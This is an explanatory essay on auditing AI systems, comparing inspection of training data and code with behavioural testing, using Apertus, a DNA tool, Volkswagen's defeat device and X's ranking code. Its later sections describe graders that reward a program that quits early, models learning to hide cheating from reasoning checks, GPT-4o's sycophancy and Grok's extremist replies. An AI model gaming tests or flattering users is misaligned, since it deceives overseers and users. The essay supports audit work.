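# Auditing large AI models: inspecting training data and code compared with testing behaviour

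## What an auditor can examine

In an audit of an artificial intelligence (AI) system, someone other than its builders checks whether a stated claim about the system or its developer is true. The auditor may be a regulator, a hired firm, an academic or a journalist. The claim may be a promise in a company's marketing or a statement that the system meets a legal standard. New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021, for example, requires automated hiring tools to be checked for unequal effects on different groups before first use and then every year. In *AI Auditing and the Access Question*, Cen and Alur list that law among several and define auditing more broadly, as evaluating a system's properties, often against criteria fixed in advance.

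*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "verification" to mean confirming a specific claim. It recommends that auditors of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, also judge companies against outside standards, because a company can make a claim with too little substance to be worth checking, such as "we thought about safety before deploying this system".

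Building a large model leaves behind data, code, logs and intermediate versions as well as the finished model. How much of a claim an auditor can check depends on which of these still exist and which the developer hands over.

### From collected text to finished product

Companies that build frontier models publish little of this trail, so it is easier to see in an openly documented model such as Apertus. Apertus is a language model, a system that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, lead the project with the supercomputing centre CSCS. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes the current version stage by stage, and the team has released its data lists, its programs and the model itself. The model comes in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, which are the numbers that a model learns in training and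 that determine its behaviour. Apertus is less capable than frontier models but goes through broadly the same stages.

Version 1.0, released in September 2025, was trained on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of text in more than 1,000 languages. Before training, programs removed personal information and any pages whose owners had opted out of automated collection, including those who opted out after the pages were collected. Version 1.5 added images and sound under the same rules. An auditor can examine the collected files, the filtering programs and a public spreadsheet of sources and licences. Some image collections include the address of the service that hosts each picture but not the page where the picture appeared, so the team could not apply page owners' opt-outs to those collections. The team documented this limitation.

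The next stage is pre-training. The model starts as an architecture, a fixed arrangement of calculations, with random weights. The training program feeds in a passage, compares the model's prediction at each point with the token that follows, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. It repeats this across the whole collection. For version 1.5, the team continued training from the final weights of version 1.0, using about 4 trillion more tokens for the smaller model and 2 trillion for the larger.

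An auditor can examine the source code from pre-training, meaning the human-written programs that prepare data, train the model and run it for users. An auditor can also examine the training settings, the proportions of each data source, logs of the prediction error, and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. Some important facts appear only in the code. For example, the Apertus training code skips a random subset of tokens when it scores predictions, to keep the model from memorising passages.

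A pre-trained model can continue a text, but it needs supervised finetuning, which is training on example conversations, to answer questions and follow instructions reliably. Apertus 1.5 was finetuned on 3,707,851 text examples, and other AI models wrote many of the answers. The team found that one borrowed collection of safety examples contained refusals of harmless requests and some harmful replies to dangerous ones, so it used one outside model to rewrite the answers and another to check them. An auditor tracing the origins of Apertus's refusals therefore also needs to examine models that other organisations built.

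In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights towards those that scored well. The grader may be a program or another model. For mathematics, the Apertus grader compares the final answer with a known one. For programming, it runs the model's code against test cases and gives a reward only if every test passes. Next, a judge model scores different answers to the same request, and training favours the higher-scoring ones. The smaller Apertus model then goes through a last round based on a published charter of principles. An auditor can examine the tasks, the graders and the judge's instructions. The attempts are also training data, since the model learns from them, but an auditor can examine them only if the developer saved them.

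Finally, the developer turns the weights into a product. It writes a system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the user's words. The default system prompt for Apertus gives the model's name and the kinds of input it accepts. Commercial developers often add filters that block certain requests or answers, and some products contain several models and a rule for routing requests among them. The product can therefore behave differently from the weights alone. Engineering mistakes can also make the copy that someone tests behave differently from the model that the developer trained. When the Apertus team converted checkpoints for evaluation, the conversion program silently dropped one setting, and the converted copies scored worse than the originals.

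A few other developers publish as much. Ai2, an American non-profit institute, released its *Olmo 3* (2025) family of models with data, code and checkpoints for every major stage, and the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar release. Three weeks after launching Olmo 3, Ai2 released an update to its largest reasoning model under nearly the same name, after another 21 days of reinforcement learning. The score on one test of instruction-following rose by more than 20 points. An audit finding about the November model would not necessarily have held for the December one.

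An auditor also needs to be careful with published code, because it may differ from the code the developer ran. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of what developers disclose about pre-training, gives credit for code that outsiders can use to train and run a model, even if it does not match the developer's internal code.

### Four objects and three kinds of access

*Auditing AI*, by Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues, divides what an auditor can examine into four objects: the training data, the training procedure, the untrained model and the trained model. An auditor who had all four could recreate the system, which is one reason companies resist handing them over.

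An auditor can inspect training data to see whether the developer cleaned it and whether some groups of people are underrepresented. The training procedure consists of high-level choices about the type of model, the goal that training optimises, the algorithm and the computing resources. Cen and Alur give the example of Facebook's formula for inferring what users liked, which counted an emoji reaction five times as heavily as a "like" and unintentionally amplified emotional content. An auditor who saw the formula could have asked the company to justify that weighting.

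The untrained model shows what goes in, what comes out and how the parts connect. When Twitter published its recommendation algorithm, for example, readers learned that half of the posts shown to a user came from accounts the user followed and half from elsewhere. Only the trained model shows how the system responds to a particular input. For that reason, Cen and colleagues consider it the most flexible and least ambiguous of the four things an auditor can examine, though they acknowledge that it reveals nothing about why the developer made its choices.

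*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes three main kinds of access that a developer can give an auditor. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and see outputs. White-box access lets the auditor examine or modify the model's weights and internal activity. Outside-the-box access gives the auditor information about how people built and used the system, such as data, code, documents and the results of internal tests. Some access falls between black-box and white-box, for example when the auditor can see the probability that the model assigned to each possible next token. Researchers disagree about how often black-box access is enough.

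The two schemes fit together as follows.

| What exists | Object | Access an auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Collected text and images, example answers, saved attempts | Training data | Outside-the-box |
| Training code, settings, graders, logs | Training procedure | Outside-the-box |
| Architecture | Untrained model | Outside-the-box, or white-box to the trained model |
| Weights, including checkpoints | Trained model | White-box |
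| Responses of the running product | Trained model, with its prompt and filters | Black-box |
| Text of the system prompt, design of the filters, internal reports, staff | None of the four | Outside-the-box |

The last row covers more than it appears to. Brundage and colleagues list records of computing use, board minutes, approval emails, user complaints and staff interviews among the things a company could open to auditors. They also use "white-box" more broadly than Casper and colleagues do, to include access to the training data. If a company says auditors had white-box access and means it in the narrower sense, the auditors may not have seen any of that data.

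### Three kinds of claim

Claims about an AI system can concern its outputs ("it does not discriminate"), the origins of its training data ("we used no pirated books") or its training process ("training did not reward deception"). Each kind calls for different evidence, though they can sound alike in a press release.

Suppose a company sells a model that scores job applications from 0 to 1 and recommends an interview for scores above 0.7. The model also writes the recruiter a short explanation of each score. The company states that the model recommends men and women at rates that differ by at most five percentage points, that it learned only from applications from people who had consented, and that training never rewarded it for hiding the real reason for a score in an explanation.

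An auditor can check the claim that a hiring model recommends men and women at similar rates by running the product. If the model recommends 34 per cent of the men and 31 per cent of the women in a large and realistic set of applications, the claim holds for that set. Cen and Alur call this similarity in rates statistical parity. The auditor can also submit pairs of applications that are identical except for the name. Social scientists tested human employers this way long before anyone tested software. In 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan found that résumés with White-sounding names drew 50 per cent more callbacks than identical ones with African-American-sounding names.

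Black-box access is enough for such a check, as long as the auditor tests the product as sold, including its cut-off, because moving the cut-off from 0.7 to 0.8 could change the gap. Inspecting the training data would be a poor substitute. Cen and colleagues, who also use hiring as an example, point out that the same dataset can produce both discriminatory and non-discriminatory systems.

A model's outputs are nearly useless for checking whether people consented to the use of their data. A model trained on stolen applications might score every candidate exactly as a model trained on applications used with consent would. Occasionally an output reveals its source, as when a model reproduces a page of someone's application word for word. The absence of such outputs proves little, especially if the developer trained the model in a way that discourages memorising, as the Apertus team did. To check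 consent, the auditor needs the training files, the consent records, and some proof that these are the files the training program read.

That proof is easy to overlook. Xu and colleagues report that their first pre-training run for the smaller model silently left out whole collections of English web text, mathematics and code. The files were scattered across personal directories, with no single list of them, and the programs that launched the run found only some. The model's abilities with text declined, and the team discarded the run and started again. At the hiring company, the worry would be that someone had added a folder of applications that nobody had permission to use, and the lack of a single list would hide that just as well.

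To find out whether training rewarded misleading explanations, an auditor has to see the grader, the training settings and a sample of scored attempts. If the grader is a short program that checks whether an explanation mentions a qualification from the job advertisement, reading it would be enough to refute the company's denial, because the program would reward a false explanation that named a qualification as readily as a true one. If the grader is another AI model, its written instructions show what the company asked for, but the auditor needs the scored attempts to see what training rewarded. Staff can explain the reasons for their choices, which may not be written down anywhere.

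A true claim about a developer's process doesn't establish how the model behaves. The model might write misleading explanations even if no grader ever rewarded them, because it learned to do so from text written by people. An auditor also can't infer a sound process from good outputs, since a careless process could produce a model whose explanations all pass a test. Cen and Alur favour black-box audits but accept that these cannot establish a developer's intentions or whether it followed good practice. Companies sometimes blur the distinction between process and outputs. "We tested the model for bias" is a claim about process, though it sounds like one about outputs, and it would be true even if the test found a great deal of bias.

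The points so far apply to a hiring model of any size. If the model consisted of thirty written rules, an auditor could read them in an afternoon and work out any applicant's score, so the source code would be enough to check the claim about outputs as well. If the company built the same product on the larger Apertus model, the auditor would have 70 billion weights to examine, all set by training on about 17 trillion tokens rather than written by a person. The central question about AI audits is which evidence supports which claim, and how the answer changes as systems grow from thirty rules to the size of Apertus and beyond.

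## Systems whose code and data can be read in full

A person can predict a system's behaviour from reading alone if its code contains the rules that decide each outcome, or if it is a learned model with few enough parts to read them all.

### A credit rule and a small model

Suppose a lender uses this rule for small loans:

- Add 20 points for an income of $30,000 a year or more.
- Add 15 points for two years or more in the current job.
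- Add 25 points for having no missed payments in the last two years.
- Subtract 10 points for less than a year at the current address.
- Approve the loan if the total is 40 or more.

The rule has four yes-or-no questions, so there are only 16 kinds of applicant, and an auditor can check them all by hand. Four of the 16 get a loan. Nobody with a missed payment gets one, because the points for income and job come to only 35. No single line of the rule disqualifies applicants for a missed payment, and the lender's own staff may not have noticed that the rule has this effect. The lender will also refuse anyone, whatever their income, who has both moved house in the past year and changed jobs in the past two years.

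*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) describes the general method. By reading a program's conditional statements ("if this, do that"), an analyst can sort the possible inputs into classes that the program treats alike, so that one test per class covers every input. Under the lender's rule, incomes of $31,000 and $310,000 belong to the same class. A tester who couldn't see the rule couldn't be sure there wasn't another cut-off at $200,000.

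Some models are short enough to read even though nobody wrote their rules. Logistic regression, a statistical method used in many clinical prediction models, multiplies each of a person's characteristics by a number called a coefficient and adds the results to a starting value. It then converts the total, z, into a probability with the formula p = 1/(1 + e^−z). A training program picks the coefficients that best fit a table of past cases.

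Suppose the lender replaces its points rule with such a model, which estimates the probability that an applicant will repay. The lender approves anyone whose estimate is 80 per cent or above, which corresponds to a total of about 1.39 or more.

| Characteristic | Coefficient | One applicant | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | | | +0.5 |
| Income, per $10,000 | +0.3 | $50,000 | +1.5 |
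| Years in current job | +0.1 | 4 | +0.4 |
| Missed payments in two years | −0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Debt, per 10 per cent of income | −0.2 | 20 per cent | −0.4 |
| Lives in the northern district | −0.7 | No | 0 |

This applicant's total is 2.0, which gives a probability of 88 per cent, so the lender approves the loan. If the same person lived in the northern district, the total would be 1.3 and the probability 79 per cent, and the lender would refuse the loan. Because the model only adds, living in the northern district lowers every applicant's total by the same 0.7. A northern applicant needs about $23,000 more income to score as well as an otherwise identical applicant elsewhere.

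The program that fitted the model does not contain the model's coefficients. Kroll and colleagues point out that such code shows the learning method but not the resulting rule, so the auditor has to ask for the coefficients as well.

To find out why the northern coefficient is −0.7, the auditor opens the training table, which lists 400 past loans. Customers outside the north repaid 255 of 300 loans, or 85 per cent. In the north, the table marks 74 of 100 loans as repaid. The odds of repayment are 255 to 45 elsewhere and 74 to 26 in the north, and the natural logarithms of those odds differ by 0.69. If northern customers resemble the others in income, job, debt and missed payments, that difference accounts for nearly all of the coefficient.

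The auditor then pulls the files on the 26 unpaid loans. Eleven of those customers had paid in full, a few weeks late. The northern branch had recorded them as defaulters, while other branches counted such loans as repaid. The auditor corrects the eleven labels, which gives the north the same 85 per cent repayment rate as everywhere else, and refitting the model brings the coefficient close to zero.

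A missing group is harder to spot, because the auditor has to think of people who are not in the table. This table has no retired customers. Everyone listed with zero years in their current job had just started work, so the model scores a retired applicant like a new employee, one point below someone with ten years' service. The auditor can trace that gap to the +0.1 coefficient for years in a job, but correcting labels won't fix it. The lender would have to collect data on retired people or judge them some other way.

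### New York's DNA software

New York City's crime laboratory, part of the Office of Chief Medical Examiner, built the Forensic Statistical Tool to interpret samples containing DNA from several people. It used the tool in about 1,350 cases between 2011 and the start of 2017. The program calculated the ratio of two probabilities, that of seeing the sample's DNA if the suspect had contributed to it and that of seeing it if the suspect had not. A ratio above 1 is evidence that the suspect contributed, and the lab described anything over 1,000 as "very strong" support. The program made a separate calculation at each of 15 loci, places on the genome where people differ, and multiplied the results.

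New York's crime lab refused for years to let defence lawyers see the code of its DNA analysis software, saying it was proprietary. In the 2016 federal prosecution of Kevin Johnson for possessing two guns, the software had produced a ratio of 156 for the DNA on one gun and 66 million for the other. According to ProPublica's *Federal judge unseals New York crime lab's software for analyzing DNA evidence*, Valerie Caproni became the first judge to order the lab to hand over the code. Nathaniel Adams, a computer scientist at a forensic consulting firm, reviewed it for the defence and concluded that there was serious reason to doubt the program worked correctly. A court order kept the details secret until October 2017, when Caproni lifted it at ProPublica's request.

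The review found a function that contradicted the lab's published method and its sworn testimony. At each locus, the function added up the frequencies of the sample's DNA variants in each of four population groups. If the sum reached 97 per cent in any group, the program left that locus out of the calculation, whether it helped the suspect or the prosecution. The lab's reports did not show when this had happened.

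The lab had taken the tool offline soon after its launch in 2011 because of a problem with its mathematics, and had rewritten parts of it. It ran a "performance check" on the new version but did not repeat the full validation study or tell the state commission that had approved the tool. A lab official later said the change had not affected the method.

Reading the function showed that the program could discard evidence in a defendant's favour, but not how often it did. In *The Right To Confront Your Accusers* (2019), Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues measured this by running the published code with the function on and off. They used the lab's 439 validation samples, which its scientists had made from the DNA of known people. The function dropped data from 104 of the samples. In 1,245 comparisons with people who had contributed to a sample, 36 results moved to a different verbal category,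 for instance from "strong" to "moderate". In 28,000 comparisons with people who had not contributed, a few results changed from clearing the person to implicating them, and about as many changed the other way.

Matthews and colleagues conclude that the function skewed results towards implicating innocent people. They base this on plots of all four ratios the program calculates, one for each population group. The lab reported only the lowest of the four, and the results on that measure are more mixed. Among people who had not contributed, 43 results moved to a category worse for the person and 73 to a better one. The function mattered most in close cases, where about four in ten results changed category. The researchers found no sign that the lab meant to disadvantage defendants, and blamed a careless repair. The lab dismissed Adams's criticisms as cosmetic and stood by the tool.

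### Volkswagen's engine software

Testing came first with Volkswagen's diesel cars. Regulators measured emissions in a laboratory, running the car on rollers through a published schedule of speeds. In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, hired West Virginia University to find out for European governments whether diesels could be clean in real use. The university's Besch, Thiruvengadam and Kappanna (2014) measured three diesel cars on the road with portable equipment. According to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015), one Volkswagen emitted nitrogen oxides at 15 to 35 times the US limit and another at 5 to 20 times.

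The road tests couldn't show whether the cause was a fault or deliberate cheating, but they prompted investigations by California and the US Environmental Protection Agency. Volkswagen engineers admitted to California's regulator on 3 September 2015 that the cars contained a "defeat device", software that turned emission controls fully on only during tests, according to a timeline from the university's emissions centre (CAFEE, 2019).

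Outsiders had to explain in detail how the device worked and how many models had it. In 2017 Contag, Li and colleagues published *How They Did It*, an analysis of the firmware, the software built into the engine's control computer. They did not have the source code, so they worked from the machine code, using technical documents that car-tuning enthusiasts trade online. They confirmed that important parts of those documents matched the code.

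The device had an innocuous name, the "customer-specific acoustic condition". If the temperatures and air pressure were in a normal range when the engine started, the software treated the drive as a test. It then repeatedly compared the distance the car had travelled with upper and lower limits stored for that point in each of several official tests. A car on the main US test, which covers 17.8 kilometres in about 31 minutes, stayed within the limits. A car in ordinary traffic soon went outside every pair of limits, and the software then switched to different settings for fuel injection and exhaust recirculation. Some firmware from December 2014, when California was already investigating, also checked whether the driver had turned the steering wheel by more than 20 degrees.

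Bosch made the control computer and wrote its code, and the carmakers filled in the numbers, including the distance limits. Contag and colleagues wrote a program to search for such limits and successfully analysed 924 firmware files with it. They found the device in 406 of them, and in 333 of those at least one pair of limits was active. In the other 73 the carmaker had entered values that no journey could match, so the device could never detect a test. Someone who read the code without the settings could not have told the two groups apart.

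The search program could detect only the Volkswagen trick. The researchers found a simpler device by hand in the Fiat 500X. It made the car clean its nitrogen-oxide trap less once the engine had been running for 26 minutes and 40 seconds, about when standard tests end. Fiat Chrysler had said that its diesels had no mechanism for detecting a laboratory test.

### The case against relying on disclosure

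Kroll and colleagues argue that disclosing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that an automated process is fair. It is insufficient partly because experts miss flaws. Heartbleed, a serious but accidental security flaw in widely used internet software, went unnoticed for two years in code that anyone could read, and the best commercial tools for finding that kind of error missed it too. Programmers can also hide malicious behaviour on purpose, and one annual contest rewards whoever does so in the most innocent-looking code.

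Even a perfect reading may not explain a particular decision, because a program's behaviour can depend on the time of day or on which version of another program is installed. Reading the code also doesn't prove that officials used it honestly. Kroll and colleagues discuss the US Diversity Visa Lottery, which picks winners at random. An official could run a flawless lottery program repeatedly until it picked the winners the official wanted, and a reviewer would find nothing wrong with the code.

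Kroll and colleagues argue that disclosure is unnecessary if designers build in other kinds of proof. Before making any decisions, an agency can publish a cryptographic commitment, which fixes its rule while keeping it secret. It can later prove that each decision followed the rule, still without revealing it. They accept that this shows only that the agency applied the same rule to everyone, and that the rule itself may be bad.

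The Volkswagen case supports the claim that disclosure isn't always necessary, since road tests led to an admission before anyone had published an analysis of the code. Outsiders can go further with tests alone. ICCT's 2019 white paper *Catching defeat devices* gives a seven-step procedure for detecting suspicious emission controls by testing the vehicle.

The DNA software is a harder case for Kroll and colleagues because the lab had not built in any proof of how it reached its results, and defence lawyers could hardly have learned of the missing loci from reports that did not list them. Many of Kroll and colleagues' arguments for secrecy are also objections to publication rather than to audits. Tax evaders would exploit a published list of the signs that trigger an inspection, but an auditor can read the list under a confidentiality order, as Adams did with the DNA code.

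### Rice's theorem

A further limit is a theorem that H. G. Rice published in 1953. It shows that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program has a given property of behaviour, if some programs have that property and others lack it.

To see why, suppose a checker could read any lending program and determine whether it would ever refuse anyone. For any unrelated program, we could write a lending program that runs it to the end and then refuses every applicant. The lending program would refuse people if the unrelated program finishes, but would never reach a refusal if it runs for ever. The checker's answer would therefore reveal whether the unrelated program finishes. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can determine this correctly in every case, so the checker cannot exist.

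The theorem applies only to methods that must work on all programs, so it does not rule out checking a particular one. An auditor can go through all 16 cases of the points rule, for example. Engineers can also write software in a restricted style that makes proof possible. Kroll and colleagues report that the aviation industry does this to ensure that guidance software never crashes, and that some programming languages make the Heartbleed error impossible.

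In practice, the number of possible inputs becomes a problem long before Rice's theorem does. Thirty yes-or-no questions about an applicant allow more than a billion combinations of answers, too many to work through one by one. An auditor can still reason about all of them at once if the program only adds and subtracts points, but reading the thirty rules may not be enough if the effect of each answer depends on the others.

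### When reading settles a question

An auditor can settle a question by reading a system's code and data only if a person can follow the rules from input to result. If the system learned those rules from data, the data table must also be small enough to check against the original records, as the auditor did with the 26 unpaid loans. Nobody could have pulled every file for a table with millions of rows.

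The auditor must read the version that made the decisions. The lab in New York used a different version of the DNA tool from the one the state commission had approved. Systems that keep learning, such as search engines and recommendation systems that adjust to users' clicks, may have changed by the time an auditor finishes reading.

Finally, the auditor has to know all of the program's inputs, including its settings and anything it reads from its surroundings. For a Volkswagen, that meant the distance limits and, in some cars, the steering wheel angle. When one of these conditions isn't met, an auditor can still learn what to test by reading the code. Matthews and colleagues knew which function to switch off because Adams and the defence team had read the code.

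## What source code reveals about a frontier model

The rules that decide what a frontier model writes are in its weights, not in its source code. Rice's theorem rules out a perfect code checker, but even a perfect one couldn't work out what weights a training program will produce without the data that the program will read.

### A training program step by step

The core of a training program is short. nanoGPT, a teaching program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, defines the model in about 300 lines and trains it in about 300 more. Companies' programs are far longer, largely because they spread the work over thousands of chips, but they repeat the same cycle of loading a passage, predicting the next token, measuring the error and adjusting the weights to reduce it. The error is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token.

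A hypothetical model has two weights and only completes the sentence "Your business plan is" with either "brilliant" or "risky". If b is the weight for "brilliant" and r the weight for "risky", the probability of "brilliant" is 1/(1 + e^−(b − r)). Both weights start at zero, so each word starts with a probability of 50 per cent.

The first training passage ends in "brilliant". The error is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. With a step size of 0.5, the program raises b by 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25 and lowers r by the same amount. This raises the probability of "brilliant" to 62 per cent and would lower the error on the same passage to 0.47.

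Suppose a model is trained on a collection of passages about a plan, and 90 of every 100 end in "brilliant". If the training steps are small enough, the model settles close to a 90 per cent probability of praising the plan. If someone replaces the files with a collection in which only 20 of every 100 passages end that way, the model settles near 20 per cent. An auditor who compared the two training programs would find no difference, even in the name of the data folder.

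A frontier model has a vast number of weights, and each passage of training text changes many of them at once. The source code doesn't show what the outcome will be. Cen and colleagues add that the outcome also depends on the starting weights, so the same training procedure can produce very different models.

### Predicting from code alone

Some behaviour follows from the code, whatever the training data. *Metamorphic testing of learned AC optimal power flow surrogates reveals representation dependence* (Peng and Jagadeesan Nair, 2026) looks for such behaviour in models that estimate the cheapest way to run an electricity grid within its physical limits. The right answer doesn't depend on how someone describes the grid, such as the order in which they list its power lines. The paper defines 13 ways to rewrite a grid's description without changing the grid, and compares each model's answers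 before and after.

The tests covered 17 models or model versions. Two of them, GridSFM-Open and LUMINA-2M, were trained models with public weights. The other 15 had random weights, so their behaviour came from the code, not training. All 17 gave different answers after at least six of the rewritings. One such failure in a random-weight model shows that its design doesn't guarantee consistency, but a pass shows only that the test found no problem.

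The researchers then compared each trained model with copies of itself that had random weights. On their summary measure, the trained and random versions passed and failed the same tests. An auditor with only the code could therefore have predicted which rewritings would make these two models' answers inconsistent, but not by how much. Training usually made the inconsistencies larger, by a median factor of 7.5 for GridSFM and 6.2 for LUMINA. When the researchers only reordered the rows describing a grid, the running cost implied by the trained GridSFM's answer changed by a median of 23 per cent.

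Peng and Jagadeesan Nair conclude that source code and a training recipe let an auditor test a model's design using random weights. To test learned behaviour, the auditor also needs the trained weights, the exact steps for preparing inputs, the values used to rescale them, the order of the input columns, and a working pipeline from input file to answer.

Only two trained models were available for the comparison, and both do narrow tasks with known symmetries. An auditor would learn much less from a language model with random weights, because it produces gibberish. The code determines properties such as the maximum length of text the model can take in, but the auditor couldn't tell from the untrained model's output whether the trained version will flatter its users.

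### X's recommendation code in 2023 and 2026

Twitter published much of its recommendation system's code in March 2023, and the company, now called X, published a new version in 2026. In both versions, hand-written code gathers posts and removes some of them, and a learned model does most of the ranking.

Twitter said in 2023 that it collected about 1,500 candidate posts for each feed and scored them with a neural network of about 48 million weights. The network took in thousands of features (measured facts about users and posts) and produced ten probabilities, such as the chance that the user would like the post. Hand-written rules then adjusted the order. In its code repository, the company lists this network among many other components, including filters and a program that calculates users' reputations.

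Twitter's formula multiplied each probability by a fixed number and added the results to produce a score. According to *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, by the New York University research centre CSMaP, a like counted for half as much as a retweet, a reply for 27 times as much, and a reply that the tweet's author answered for 75 times as much.

Suppose the network gives one post a 10 per cent chance of a like, 2 per cent of a retweet and 1 per cent of a reply. Leaving out the other terms, its score is 0.05 + 0.02 + 0.27 = 0.34. A second post has a 30 per cent chance of a like, 5 per cent of a retweet and 0.1 per cent of a reply. It scores about 0.23, so it ranks lower even though it is more likely to be liked. The formula shows that Twitter weighted replies heavily, but an auditor would have needed the trained network and data about the user to find out which posts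 the network predicted would attract replies.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan writes in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* that Twitter couldn't release either without violating users' privacy. The code also lacked the multipliers, which Twitter changed often, stored elsewhere and had to publish separately. It did reveal that Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four. The company had advertised priority for subscribers' replies, but not this boost to their posts. Narayanan warns against reading the figure as two to four times the audience, because reach also depends on how users react to what they see.

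X published its first 2026 code release on 20 January, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. X (2026) says it has removed "every single hand-engineered feature" and most of the hand-written rules. The ranking model is now a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. X adapted it from the published code of the language model Grok-1. The model reads a user's history of likes, replies and shares and predicts 15 possible actions, from liking a post to reporting it.

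X's system differs less from the 2023 version than some coverage implied. Twitter's own description shows that the 2023 system already calculated scores from a neural network's predictions, although a researcher quoted in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) said it used actual counts of likes and shares. X has since removed most of the hand-made material around the network, and with it much of what an outsider could read.

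An outsider can still learn some definite things from the new code. It removes posts the user has already seen and posts from accounts the user has blocked. The network scores each candidate without access to the others, so a post's score can't depend on which posts it is competing with. The 15 predicted actions also include "dwell", or lingering over a post. In 2023 Narayanan was pleased to find no sign of dwell time in Twitter's formula, because rewarding it spreads posts that people stare at but would never share. An outsider can find this change in what the company measures and scores by comparing the two releases, without running the model.

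X left the multipliers out of the January release "for security reasons". John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Engadget that the "redacted" code made real auditing impossible. In May X added a miniature trained model so outsiders could at least run the program. In August it published the multipliers, the filters and the model's configuration, which made the published code 10 to 15 times larger, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. The August additions address part of Thickstun's complaint, but they don't include the training data, which Mohsen Foroughifar, another researcher in the Engadget article, asked for. That data could make the model biased regardless of the code around it.

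In Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, the social scientist Gregor Wiedemann argues that a political slant no longer has to appear in the code. If a model learns that anger keeps people on the platform, he reasons, X's owner, Elon Musk, doesn't need programmers to write in a political preference. Wiedemann bases this on how such models learn and which posts attract reactions, rather than on a test of X's model. Reading the code can't show whether X's model has learned such a slant.

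Readers also cannot tell whether X runs the code it publishes. In July, Musk promised to invite third parties to check this, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026).

Source code is therefore weak evidence of what a model will do, but strong evidence of what the developer rewarded, filtered and ran, if the auditor has the version the developer used. Four kinds of problem show how much an auditor can learn from the code.

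### Graders that reward the wrong thing

Suppose a grader runs a model's program against tests and gives full marks if the process exits without an error. A program that quits before the first test also exits without an error, so it gets full marks. An auditor can spot this flaw by reading a few lines of the grader's code. Testing the finished model might miss it, especially if the model uses the trick only on problems it can't solve.

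Rewards can also go wrong with no bug in the code. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily, a fault known as sycophancy. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. In an explanation quoted by the programmer Willison (2025), OpenAI said it had made several changes that each looked beneficial alone but may have caused the problem in combination. One was an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

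In a hypothetical example of how that can happen, a frank answer scores 0.7 on the primary signal and 0.4 on predicted user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. The frank answer scores higher on the primary signal alone. If the developer adds approval with a multiplier of 0.3, the frank answer gets 0.82 and the flattering one 0.87, so training pushes the model towards flattery.

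An auditor who read the reward code would have seen the new term and could have asked whether users might reward agreement, but the size of the effect would have been much harder to foresee. OpenAI had all the code and could run the model as much as it liked. Its pre-launch evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Neither reading the code nor testing the model was enough here, though a tester who had read the reward code would have known what to look for.

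A third fault is exposing a model's private reasoning to the grader. Many models write out this reasoning before they answer, and developers use it to check for bad intentions. If a grader penalises a model for admitting in its reasoning that it is cheating, the model may learn to cheat without the admission. Some developers therefore remove the reasoning before sending an attempt to the grader. If the program that removes it fails on one type of task, training will unintentionally influence what the model writes in its reasoning.

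Anthropic disclosed in April 2026 that an error had given the reward code access to the model's reasoning in about 8 per cent of the reinforcement-learning episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error had affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Users could hardly have discovered it from the models' answers. Someone who traces the reward code's inputs can find such an error, and in 2026 a few outsiders began reading training code inside AI companies. The training logs then show how many episodes the error affected, but neither the code nor the logs show how much the model's reasoning changed as a result.

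### Errors in preparing data

Code that prepares data can lose or scramble it without stopping the training run, as when the Apertus team's launch programs missed whole collections of text. Peng and Jagadeesan Nair found a smaller error in GridSFM. The program joins a list of power lines to a list of transformers and should continue the numbering from one to the next, but it advances the count by the number of lists instead of the number of items in them. In a grid with 600 lines, a transformer that should be number 601 can get a number that already belongs to a line.

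The researchers also found three questionable design choices in the same part of the program. In one, the program turns the sign of a power flow into a category, even when the flow is so close to zero that the sign is just rounding noise.

To find the source of the inconsistency, the researchers replaced intermediate values in the calculation with consistent ones. In one test case, the model's inconsistency score was 30.48. Replacing two sets of features lowered it only to 30.47, but when they also replaced the information about loops in the grid, it fell to 0.00005. The researchers had identified possible causes by reading the code, but they had to run the model to find out which part of the calculation mattered.

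They didn't test a repaired model. GridSFM learned from the faulty inputs and may have adapted to them, so correcting the program without retraining could make the model's answers worse.

### Hidden instructions

Editing a model's prompt, the instructions that precede the user's words, can change its behaviour within minutes. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began replying to unrelated posts on X with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt, bypassing its review process for such changes. The company then began publishing Grok's prompts.

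In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler. xAI blamed an update to a code path "upstream" of the bot, not the underlying language model. The company said that for 16 hours outdated code had added instructions to the prompt, including one to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering, which led it to give extremist replies to extremist posts.

Both explanations came from xAI, but an auditor with access could check them. Records of changes to the prompt would show who altered it and when. The auditor could also run the same weights with and without the added instructions. If xAI was right, the behaviour should appear only with those instructions. This test would require the code that assembles the complete prompt as well as the file xAI calls the system prompt, because the July instructions came from outside that file.

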